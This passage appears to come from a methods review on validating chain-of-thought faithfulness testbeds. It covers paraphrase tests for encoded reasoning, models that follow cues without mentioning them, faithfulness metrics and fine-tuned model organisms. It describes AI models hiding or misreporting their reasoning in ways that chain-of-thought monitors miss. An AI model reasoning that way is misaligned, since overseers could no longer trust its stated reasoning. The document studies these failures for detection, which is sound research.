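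As $p_{\text{orig}}$ approaches 1, its logarithm approaches zero and $r$ becomes very large. The score then approaches 1 for any fixed $p_{\text{none}}$ below 1. This will probably happen often with reasoning models, because a model that has just written its conclusion usually gives a very high probability to the answer that follows.

A difference in confidence can therefore reverse a comparison. Suppose a testbed's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5 when it can't reason, and a reference model's falls from 0.999999 to 0.9999. The testbed scores 0.97 and the reference model 0.98. The scores are nearly identical, and the reference model seems to depend on its reasoning slightly more, although it hardly depends on it at all.

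The other two scores have the same flaw. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of an answer from 0.9999 to 0.9995, Paraphrasability is about −0.67, which looks like strong evidence of encoding. A validation that uses these scores should also report the two probabilities and their plain difference, and apply its equivalence margin to that difference. It should also report how often the most likely answer changes, which is easier to interpret when both probabilities are extreme.

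### Paraphrasing larger reasoning models

There are few published paraphrase results for large reasoning models. The most detailed study of models that natively write long reasoning, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), covers nine open models with only 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose problems that every model had solved and cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length. Another model paraphrased everything before the cut, and the original model then generated eight continuations from the paraphrased text.

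The models still solved most problems. But in mathematics, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, such as inserting a false fact, a wrong step or an encyclopedia paragraph. This comparison is a little unfair, because the paraphrase rewrote all the reasoning up to the cut, while every other change affected only the last step. On science and logic problems, inserted noise lowered accuracy more than paraphrasing did.

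The loss can be explained without encoded reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues argue that the models lost some of their habit of expressing doubt, which helps them catch mistakes. About 15% of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt (such as "wait" or "let me check"), compared with about 7% in the paraphrased text and about 8% in the models' continuations of it. Adding "Wait" after the paraphrase raised the share of logic problems that a model solved in most of its attempts by about 3 points at the earliest cut, but by less than half a point at the last two. This weakly supports their explanation.

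Paraphrasing also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models, by 22% to 62% on average. The other two wrote more than three times their usual amount. One of these, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote even more after every other kind of change, so paraphrasing was probably not the cause of its longer reasoning.

Many small testbed models learn from tidy reasoning that contains no doubt, so a paraphrase has no expressions of doubt to remove. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy by the same amount in a testbed with encoded reasoning and in a reference model, it may have done so by removing the code from the testbed's reasoning and the expressions of doubt from the reference model's. The experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by telling the paraphraser to keep expressions of doubt, then counting them before and after.

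Researchers have mostly tested larger models differently. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes using a Claude model to paraphrase 10,000 correct samples of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers then fine-tuned the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on either the original or the paraphrased text. Both versions led to nearly the same accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained on empty reasoning, or trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. So the reasoning helped mostly through its content rather than its exact wording, and extra tokens alone did not replace it.

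Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) repeated this kind of test on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, accuracy was about 86% after training on either version and about 16% after training on empty reasoning.

These results are reassuring about encoded reasoning in mathematics, but they don't show how the finished model would respond if someone reworded its reasoning as it worked. When Anthropic tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even with no rewording. The format may affect a testbed and a reference model by different amounts, so each needs a run with the format and no rewording.

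*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes an ambiguity in the retraining test. A fall in accuracy may mean that the paraphraser removed a hidden code, or that it damaged ordinary content the model needed. If accuracy holds, there may have been no code, or the paraphraser may have left it intact. A testbed is also usually much smaller than its reference model, which adds to the ambiguity because, in Anthropic's experiments, paraphrasing in a less consistent style did more harm, especially to smaller models.

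An encoded organism can help here because its builders know the code. They can check that the paraphraser removes the code from the organism's text without lowering the control's accuracy, and then use the same paraphraser on the reference model. The check only shows that the paraphraser can remove that particular code, and a real model might use a subtler one.

When the paraphrase takes place also matters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that a model could do several steps of hidden reasoning and then write the result in plain language. An occasional paraphrase would destroy the hidden steps but preserve the result. Liu and colleagues paraphrase the finished reasoning, which normally includes the conclusion, so Paraphrasability could be near zero even if the model had encoded all its reasoning before the conclusion. A better test is to paraphrase at several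 points before the conclusion and let the model continue each time.

As recently as November 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* said it was not entirely clear how far current models keep their behaviour and performance when their reasoning is paraphrased. A testbed with encoded reasoning therefore has no well-established counterpart among frontier models. It can still be useful for testing detectors, but claiming that it resembles a particular reference model would require new paraphrase data from that model.

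### Whether models notice the change

A model that realises someone has altered its reasoning might respond to the tampering itself. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2, could detect such changes. They altered half of the chains of thought and warned the models that this might have happened.

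The models usually did only slightly better than chance, and sometimes worse, at detecting when the first half of the reasoning had been paraphrased or replaced with another model's. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. When Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had been paraphrased and asked which, they picked the right step only a few percent of the time. But when the change was an irrelevant extra step, the models located it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on MMLU-Pro questions.

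So awareness of tampering probably doesn't explain much of the effect of a paraphrase, but it could matter more when the replacement is obviously irrelevant. A model can also react to a change without reporting it. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, one model responded to an inserted paragraph about slavery by writing that its problem was about a two-digit number, then returned to the problem. As with truncation, a model that can keep reasoning after the replacement may redo the missing work, so the experimenter has to make it answer immediately.

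### Editing structured steps

When an experimenter edits free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what the new answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer first marks each item of a rubric true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to the grade. If the experimenter changes one item from true to false, there is exactly one correct new grade.

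They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and measured how often each model's answer agreed with its own structure, how often its new answer agreed with an edited structure, and how often both were true. The table gives simple averages over the 12 models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Task | Structure | Agrees with own structure | Agrees with edited structure | Both |
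|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to smaller questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | Query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each step | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last percentages, and conclude that models often look consistent with their own structures but fail to update their answers when someone edits them. That is true in many individual cases, but the gap exaggerates the effect of editing. If a model agreed with its structure 70% of the time before an edit and, independently, 70% of the time after it, it would agree both times in only 49% of cases. The gap would be 21 points even though editing made no difference. Comparing the first two percentages is a better way to measure the effect, and it shows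 a modest fall for chemistry grading and a rise for tables.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, ignored edits most clearly on the programming task. Its answers matched its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time, but matched an edited record only 17% of the time. The original program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the real output and disregard the record. Smaller models often followed the edited record more closely, perhaps because they were less able to run the program themselves. A small testbed could therefore follow edits more faithfully than its reference model just because it is less capable.

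Some failures may be mistakes in applying the rule. When Somov and colleagues let models pass the structure to a tool that calculated the answer, the gap fell below 3 points in most cases. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the calculation. But the tool also changes the task, because the model only has to copy the edited structure, not choose between it and the original problem. A cleaner check would give the model the edited structure without the original problem. If it then gets the right answer, it can apply the rule, and its failure when the problem is present more likely comes from ignoring the edit.

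Telling models more firmly to follow the edited structure did not help consistently. Training them to prefer answers that followed it worked better on some tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases meeting both conditions rose from 52% to 73% in chemistry grading but barely changed in claim checking (31% to 29%). A testbed's builders could therefore change how it responds to edits without making its ordinary reasoning more faithful.

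These results also don't describe reasoning models directly, because Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The arithmetic testbed uses the same kind of edit, but an experimenter who wanted to compare it with a reasoning model would have to insert a structured step into that model's reasoning and let the model continue.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a similar test with free-form text, placing a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the reasoning of 12 open reasoning models. They counted an output as faithful if the argument changed the position taken in the reasoning or the answer, and if the reasoning and answer stayed consistent or explained any change of position. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 28%.

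The definition counts a model as unfaithful if it ignores the flawed argument, works through the problem properly and answers correctly, but doesn't identify what was wrong with the argument. The model's own reasoning may nevertheless be an accurate account of how it reached the answer. The gpt-oss models often failed where the inserted argument ended and their own reasoning began, so their low scores may partly reflect a habit of starting again without commenting on the argument.

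The effect of training is more informative for a testbed. In the Olmo-3-7B family, 61% of cases were faithful after supervised fine-tuning and 51% after further reinforcement learning. In MiMo-7B, the share fell from 60% to 46%. Like the OR1 result, this suggests that reinforcement learning changes how a model responds to edits. The Olmo result is also relevant to Liu and colleagues' baseline, since their starting model belongs to the same family. They acknowledge that a starting model may not be healthy, so an organism that barely differs from this baseline could be close to healthy, or the baseline could already have some of the fault.

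## From separate checks to a verdict

Running the checks on both models produces a list of matches and mismatches. The weight each result deserves depends on whether its check can tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning. If it can't, two models may get the same score for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

### Whether the checks detect unfaithfulness

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava test this with pairs of edited models that give the same answer for different reasons. Each pair comes with two explanations, one fitting each model. A good measure should give the higher score to the explanation that fits the model under test. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

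$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon}_i,\,\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > \mathcal{F}_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the measure, $Z$ is the set of pairs, $\bar{M}$ is the model under test, $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ is the explanation that fits that model, and $\tilde{\varepsilon}_i$ is the one that fits the other model. A perfect measure scores 1, and one that assigns random numbers scores 0.5.

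There were four tasks:

- **Fact checking.** Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one model says no because it takes her to be a researcher, and the other because it takes her to be a lawyer.
- **Analogy.** Both models complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with France, one because both cities are capitals and the other only because both are cities in those countries.
- **Object counting.** Both models count two fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit, but one of them classes the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture.
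- **Multi-step questions.** The answer depends on several facts, one of which differs between the models without changing the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures. Four alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, replacing it with dots, adding a mistake or paraphrasing it. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the prompt that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The other two, simulatability and counterfactual edits, apply only to explanations written after the answer. The table gives the diagnosticity of the first five, for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B.

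| Measure | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

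No measure scored significantly above 0.5 in every case. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight scores above 0.5 and five of them significantly so. Even at its best score, 0.61, it failed to identify the right explanation in about four pairs out of ten.

Some of the scores are so far below 0.5 that the measure must be systematically scoring the wrong explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that this happens because shortened text is unfamiliar to the model. It may also happen because, in the main experiments, they "edited" a model by stating the new fact in its prompt. The faithful explanation largely repeats that fact, so the fact is still in the prompt when the explanation is removed. Neither reason explains why Qwen did so well on fact checking.

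They also found that continuous scores, which record how far the answer's probability moved, beat yes/no versions of the same measures in every comparison. On fact checking, the measure that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 in its continuous version and 0.008 in its yes/no version. But the formula counts a tie as a failure, and yes/no measures produce many ties. If such a measure called each explanation faithful at random with probability $q$, its diagnosticity would be $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. So 0.5 is the wrong baseline for yes/no measures, and ties probably account for much of the gap. Counting each tie as half a success would make the comparison fairer.

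### Whether the edits took hold

All of this assumes that each model reasons from its edited fact. To check, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the supposedly faithful explanation was easier for each model to predict than the other one. It nearly always was on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, where the edits contradict well-known facts. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 therefore comes from the task with the least trustworthy labels. Passing this check is also fairly weak evidence, because a sentence that repeats the prompt is easy to predict whether or not the model used it to answer.

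They repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, a method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. They report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two sets of scores and conclude that the editing method makes little difference. However, these correlations include two measures that scored close to zero under both methods. Across the five measures in the table above, the correlation on fact checking is about −0.3. For example, the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

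A check's diagnosticity also depends on the model. On object counting, paraphrasing scored 0.74 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.94 for a 72-billion-parameter one, while the score for replacing the reasoning with dots fell from 0.33 to 0.08. A check that works on a small testbed may therefore fail, or give reversed results, on the reference model. When the reference model is open, the experimenter should measure diagnosticity on both it and the testbed.

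### Checks against human judgement

Another way to evaluate the measures is to compare them with people's judgements, as *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) does for four models. On its scale, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. On logic questions, cutting the reasoning short scored −11 for Llama-3.1-8B and −15 for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding mistakes did better than paraphrasing for all four models, contrary to what Zaman and Srivastava's results would suggest. The ranking of the measures seems to depend on which ground truth is used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that the ground truth in such evaluations is tied to particular tasks and constructions.

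*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reanalysed 1,303 labelled chains of thought from this benchmark. Of the chains labelled unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer, compared with 52% in an earlier version of the labels. Whether the answer was wrong was enough to predict the label with an AUC of 0.70, at least as well as any of the automatic measures.

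They then looked at right and wrong answers separately. On right answers, three automatic measures reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, though two of them did so only after the researchers reversed their direction. On wrong answers, no automatic measure did detectably better than chance. A language model judge did better on both, but its AUC fell from 0.83 on right answers to 0.68 on wrong ones.

One of the reversed measures, which removes single steps and records how much the answer's probability changes, had an AUC of 0.35 in the intended direction. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its reasoning looks unnecessary. Truncation calls for the same caution, since low dependence on the text isn't always a sign of a false account.

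The human annotators could not see what the models computed, and Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels. The result still matters for cue experiments, because most of them plant wrong cues and then study the wrong answers that follow. A validation should at least compare the two models separately on right and wrong answers, so that a difference in accuracy is not mistaken for a difference in faithfulness.

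### What each mechanism predicts

The checks don't measure the same thing, so they shouldn't be averaged into one faithfulness score. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one measure at a time and then tested them on the others. Training on the added-mistakes measure made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. One likely reason is that a model passes the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer but passes the others by changing it.

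The pattern of results across checks is more useful than a total. Suppose a model has followed a professor's cue without mentioning it. It may have settled on the answer in advance, been gradually nudged towards it, or worked it out internally while writing filler. Or the case may be an omitted cue, where the text helps determine the answer, for example by ruling out two of four options, and the unmentioned cue then decides between the other two. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes reasoning like this, which influences the answer but omits a crucial part of the decision.

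The table gives the result that each mechanism predicts in its pure form. The cue stays in the prompt except in the last row.

| Check | Settled answer | Gradual nudging | Internal computation | Omitted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the cue in the reasoning | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Probe or steer before the reasoning | Works | May work | May work | May work |
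| Force an answer before the reasoning | Cued answer | Often another answer | Often another answer | Often another answer |
| Cut the reasoning at several points | Flat curve | Rising curve | Rising curve | Rising curve |
| Edit a key step, then force an answer | Same answer | Answer often changes | Same answer | Answer often changes |
| Replace the reasoning with unrelated text of equal length | Same answer | Answer often changes | Same answer | Answer often changes |
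| Keep the reasoning but delete the cue from the prompt | Unclear | Same answer | Answer often changes | Answer often changes |

When two mechanisms have the same entry in a row, that check can't distinguish them. Neither the acknowledgement rate nor paraphrasing, which is mainly a test for encoded reasoning, can distinguish any of the four. Forcing an early answer separates a settled answer from the other three mechanisms, but doesn't separate those three from one another. Replacing the text separates nudging and omission from the other two, but not from each other.

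Three checks are enough to separate all four mechanisms: forcing an answer before the reasoning, replacing the reasoning, and deleting the cue. Dropping any one leaves at least one pair of mechanisms that the other two can't reliably distinguish. The entry for a settled answer in the last row is unclear because the written justification may be enough by itself to produce the answer.

On a closed model, outsiders may have only the acknowledgement rate, which is compatible with every column.

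The table also shows why two reasonable measures can disagree about the same model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires the text to be sufficient to predict the answer, complete (it captures everything in the prompt that matters for the answer), and necessary for producing the answer. Nudged reasoning could meet all three requirements and still fail an acknowledgement test.

Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model did so in 54.3%, but one of the paper's necessity measures scored Qwen3-8B lower. The paper treats this disagreement as a failure of the necessity measure. That may be right, but the paper also says that the three properties are logically independent, so a model could acknowledge hints more often and still depend less on its reasoning.

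Real models probably mix these mechanisms. If a model has a settled answer on half the questions and is nudged on the rest, its averages will fall between the columns and may look like a fifth mechanism. So it's better to run the checks several times on each question and group the questions by their pattern of results before averaging.

### A worked verdict

Here is an example with invented numbers. A testbed's builders trained it to follow a professor's cue without mentioning the cue, and they want to know whether it resembles an open-weight reference model. They matched the questions for difficulty and fixed the equivalence margins in advance.

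| Check | Testbed | Reference | Control | 90% interval for testbed minus reference | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, professor cue | 28% | 25% | 71% | −2 to 8 points | 10 points | Match |
| Acknowledgement, metadata cue | 24% | 25% | 65% | −16 to 14 points | 10 points | Undecided |
| Area over the truncation curve | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.31 to −0.25 | 0.10 | Mismatch |

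The testbed matches the reference model on the professor cue, and the control's rate of 71% suggests that the training produced the match. The metadata rates are even closer, but they come from only 50 cue-following cases in the testbed and 40 in the reference model. The interval extends beyond the margin on both sides, so that result is undecided.

On truncation, the whole interval lies outside the margin, which is evidence of a real difference. The control is also much closer to the reference model than the testbed is. Training the testbed not to mention the professor has brought it closer to the reference model in what it writes, but moved it further away in how much its answers depend on what it writes.

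Before accepting the mismatch, the experimenter should run the random-token control on both models and check whether either keeps reasoning after the cut. If only the reference model does, correcting for it would widen the gap.

If the mismatch survives, the builders can say that the testbed resembles the reference model in how often it acknowledges a professor's cue on these questions. That resemblance may be enough for testing software that scans reasoning for mentions of a professor. They can't say the same about other cues, because the metadata result is undecided. They also shouldn't use the testbed to evaluate a tool that detects or removes answers settled in advance, since the reference model seems to produce far fewer of those.

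The mismatch also doesn't show that the reference model reasons faithfully. The model doesn't mention the cue in 75% of the cases where it follows the cue, and an area of 0.31 is compatible with nudging, internal computation or an omitted cue.

Counting one match, one mismatch and one undecided result as a draw would be a mistake, because the results don't carry equal weight. A match is worth little if a testbed with the wrong mechanism would usually match too. Suppose that testbeds with the right mechanism match on acknowledgement 90% of the time and those with the wrong one 60% of the time. Suppose also that testbeds with the right mechanism fail on truncation 10% of the time and those with the wrong one 80% of the time. If the two checks are otherwise independent, the results multiply the odds that the mechanisms are the same by

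$$\frac{0.9}{0.6} \times \frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 0.19.$$

Even odds would fall to a probability of about 16%. The match raises the odds by half, and the mismatch divides them by eight.

Nobody knows these rates for real testbeds, but builders could estimate them by running the whole comparison on models whose mechanisms they know. It should usually find a match between two copies of a post-hoc organism trained with different random seeds, but not between a post-hoc organism and an internalised one. If the comparison can't distinguish those pairs, it is unlikely to be informative about a frontier model.

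### Predicting what an intervention will do

A testbed can match a reference model on every existing check because its builders kept adjusting it until it did. A more demanding test is to use it to make a prediction:

1. Choose an intervention that played no part in building the testbed.
2. Try it on the testbed and the control.
3. Write down the size of the effect expected in the reference model, and what result would count as a failure.
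4. Try it on the reference model.
5. Check whether the testbed predicted the result better than the control did, and better than a simple guess.

This is close to what biologists mean by predictive validity. Training methods meant to improve faithfulness are good candidates for the intervention. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes one that rewards a chain of thought if a second model, the simulator, can use it to predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. When the question contains a cue, the changed version is usually the same question without it. For example, if the model writes that it is deferring to a professor, the simulator can predict that the answer would be different without that cue. When a chain of thought misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to mention the cue's influence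 and then trains on the new version.

The table gives the geometric mean of how often the simulator catches a cue's influence and how often it correctly reports none.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues not used in training | Qwen3-4B | 35% | 61% |
| Cues not used in training | Qwen3-235B | 35% | 70% |
| Medical exam questions, after training on general ones | gpt-oss-20b | 25% | 72% |
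| Cues against an option | Qwen3-235B | 53% | 57% |

The gains carried over well to new cues and new subjects, but not between training on cues and training on more general changes to a question. Hase and Potts also trained the model directly on cues against an option, such as a note marking that option as incorrect. The model learned the training examples perfectly but hardly improved on new questions.

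The paper trains each model separately and does not use small models to forecast the results for large ones. A forecast based on Qwen3-4B would have been a gain of 26 points for Qwen3-235B, which actually gained 35. The direction is right and the size is roughly right, but anyone might have guessed that training for faithfulness would improve a faithfulness score. Harder tests would be to predict the failure on cues against an option or to predict which of two methods works better. On gpt-oss-120b, for example, this training raised the score by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method that also trains models on rewritten reasoning, raised it by 5.

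Testing a steering method only on a small model can lead researchers to abandon one that works on a larger model. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models by adding a direction to their activations, aiming to make the models mention cues more often. On MMLU questions with a professor's cue, this had almost no effect on Gemma-3 4B but raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's chains that mentioned the cue from 62% to 89%. When the larger model chose the cued answer, the share of chains that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

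The models' acknowledgement rates before steering were too similar to suggest that steering would affect the models differently. On GPQA, averaged over four cues, the smaller model mentioned the cue in 52% of chains before steering and the larger one in 47%. Steering changed these rates by −1 and +7 percentage points, respectively. Within the larger model, a direction built from one cue or dataset generally worked about as well on another as a direction built from that other cue or dataset. Steering apparently transferred more easily between cues than between models.

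The difference between the models may partly come from the method. Nguyen and colleagues pushed both models' activations by the same absolute amount, although the activations may differ in scale, and they used overfitted probes to choose the layer. The effect of training also varied by model in Sun and colleagues' experiments. On one dataset, training on one way of altering the reasoning improved the score on a different way in 75% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 58% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54% for Gemma-3-4B. Llama and Qwen are about the same size, so size can't be the whole explanation.

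Researchers can test detectors the same way, by training them on a testbed and trying them elsewhere. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on two kinds of constructed unfaithfulness and tested them on the human-labelled chains. For one kind, they gave a model the right answer and told it to write convincing steps towards that answer, much as Liu and colleagues did for their post-hoc organism. For the other, they kept cases where a model first answered wrongly, then switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

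Probes could detect instructed unfaithful reasoning in all seven models, but did no better than chance on the human-labelled chains. Probes trained on hinted mathematics problems carried over to wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, with an average AUC of 0.62, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Probes trained on hinted logic problems carried over in Qwen but not in Llama, and Qwen's result was weaker. These are small effects measured against imperfect labels. Some of the hinted cases may not be real cue-following, since Llama solved 59% of those problems on another attempt without the hint. But instructed unfaithful reasoning is clearly a risky basis for a detector, even though it is cleaner and easier to control.

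After a failed prediction, builders will want to adjust the testbed until it gives the right result. That may improve the testbed, but they can't then count the same intervention as a successful prediction. They need to choose a new intervention and write down its predicted effect before trying it on the reference model.

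## What each design choice gains in realism and loses in ground truth

When a testbed fails to predict how the reference model behaves, its builders have to decide what to change. Most changes that make a testbed more like a frontier model also make it harder to know what produced the testbed's answers. An extra measurement can often recover some of that information, but builders need to plan it before training the model.

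### Moving away from symbols and single steps

The arithmetic testbed trades nearly all realism for control. Its model was trained from scratch on numbers and writes only one step, so a single edit to that step shows whether the answer depends on it. Researchers can relax each restriction separately.

Starting from a pretrained model gives the testbed the vocabulary and background knowledge that cue experiments need. But the model also has habits that the testbed's builders didn't choose, such as settling on an answer before it reasons. Running every check on the starting model and the control model shows what the unfaithfulness training changed, although it doesn't explain the habits that were already there.

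Natural-language reasoning lets researchers measure acknowledgements and paraphrase the reasoning, but a judge has to interpret the text, so the measured rates depend on the judge. Keeping the inputs structured can limit this loss of ground truth. If two prompts differ in a single attribute, comparing the answers shows whether that attribute affects the answer, even when the reasoning is vague.

Longer reasoning lets researchers plot how the answer changes as the reasoning is cut off at different points (truncation curves), and it gives the model room to express doubt and correct itself. It also gives the model several routes to the same answer, so an edit that leaves the answer unchanged may show only that the edited step was redundant. Sampling continuations from several points in the reasoning recovers some of the lost information, and using tasks that provably need written steps, such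 as group multiplication, recovers more.

### Planting a known rule

Some testbeds combine a pretrained model with a precisely known cause for its decisions. For *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, to make yes/no decisions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the prompt describes a car by ten attributes, including its age and price, and the model recommends whether to buy it. One simple rule is to buy any car from 2010 or earlier, and the most complex rules combine four attributes. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

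A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions with the true rule, a third learned to cite only irrelevant attributes, and the rest learned only to answer. Zhong and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict its decisions. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool. When explanations were false or missing, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each attribute improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and most other tools helped little.

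The false explanations are clearly unfaithful, but they aren't chains of thought. The model writes each one after its decision, so the builders can be certain that it didn't influence the decision, but they have no prior reasoning to cut short or replace. They could train the model to write the explanation first, but would then have to measure whether the decision had come to depend on it.

The ground truth is also limited to which attributes determine the decision, and doesn't cover how the network computes it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge giving up some realism, but argue that a tool that fails in this favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. That is reasonable if the setting is easier in every way that matters to the tool, but it may not be, because fine-tuning can change much more than the decision rule.

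### What fine-tuning damages

Wang and colleagues propose three criteria for a model organism. It should show the intended behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise, keep its general abilities, and produce natural outputs. They apply the last criterion to both the model's reasoning and its internal activity, neither of which should show obvious signs of the training.

The test of whether the reasoning is natural uses school mathematics problems that the organism and its base model (here, the model it started from) both solve correctly. An AI judge sees a few labelled examples and then guesses which model wrote each of 100 other chains of thought. The organism scores 100% if the judge does no better than chance and 0% if the judge is always right.

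They ran this test on 80 of the planted-rule organisms, all trained only to answer yes or no about cars. The average score was 46.7%, which means the judge identified the writer about 77% of the time. So training on one-word answers about cars visibly changed how the models reasoned about mathematics. The quality of their ordinary conversation also fell, to 85.7% of the base model's, but their MMLU scores dropped by only a few percent.

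This damage doesn't seem specific to unfaithful explanations. In a smaller check, the judge was right 54% to 88% of the time for four organisms trained to give false explanations, and 72% to 86% for four trained to give true ones. With 100 chains per organism, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the check provides no evidence that false explanations do more harm.

Other public model organisms have similar problems, according to Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*. Most of those tested did well on MMLU, but they followed precise instructions less reliably than their base models and had less coherent preferences. One organism, built on the reasoning model Qwen3-14B and trained to defer to users, used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%. Several organisms also repeated their training material unprompted. In one set of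 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents, and in a sample of these, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt.

Some commenters on the post dispute its interpretation. One of the developers of the deferring organism replied that they had trained it without reasoning, in a format with no reasoning markers, which probably explains the drop to 56%. Another commenter said that an organism trained to play a character should follow instructions less precisely. Both objections seem fair, but the developer's explanation also shows a risk in building faithfulness testbeds, since training a reasoning model on answers alone can damage the reasoning that the testbed is supposed to study. If the model then often skips its reasoning, that alone will make its answers look independent of the reasoning.

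### Preference training and merging

The planted-rule organisms learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Preference training instead uses two responses to each prompt and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 organisms with preference training, using the same rules. The judge's accuracy fell to about 55%, which raised the average naturalness score to about 88%, and conversation quality rose to about 94% of the base model's.

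However, preference training makes the behaviour harder to install. The default settings worked for all 20 organisms with the simplest rules but for only 7 of the 20 with the most complex ones, and the researchers had to search for settings that worked for the rest. A builder who switches to preference training should therefore remeasure how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger.

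*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also finds that supervised fine-tuning preserves a model's earlier behaviour less well than reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model. This comparison is less controlled because it averages over different models for each method.

Wang and colleagues found that adding ordinary chat data to the training to keep a model normal made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons on a new suite of medical organisms, by 3 to 16 points. The organisms picked up the style of the added data. For example, 11.1% of their chains used bullet lists after training on one chat dataset, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

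Their other remedy is merging, which averages the weights of the organism and its base model:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

Setting $q = 1$ gives the organism, and $q = 0$ gives the base model. One medical organism was trained to favour aggressive treatment for young patients. Its bias was about as common at $q = 0.8$ as at full strength, and fell below the researchers' threshold only at $q = 0.6$ or less. As $q$ decreased, the organism's reasoning naturalness rose from 91% to 100% and its medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's.

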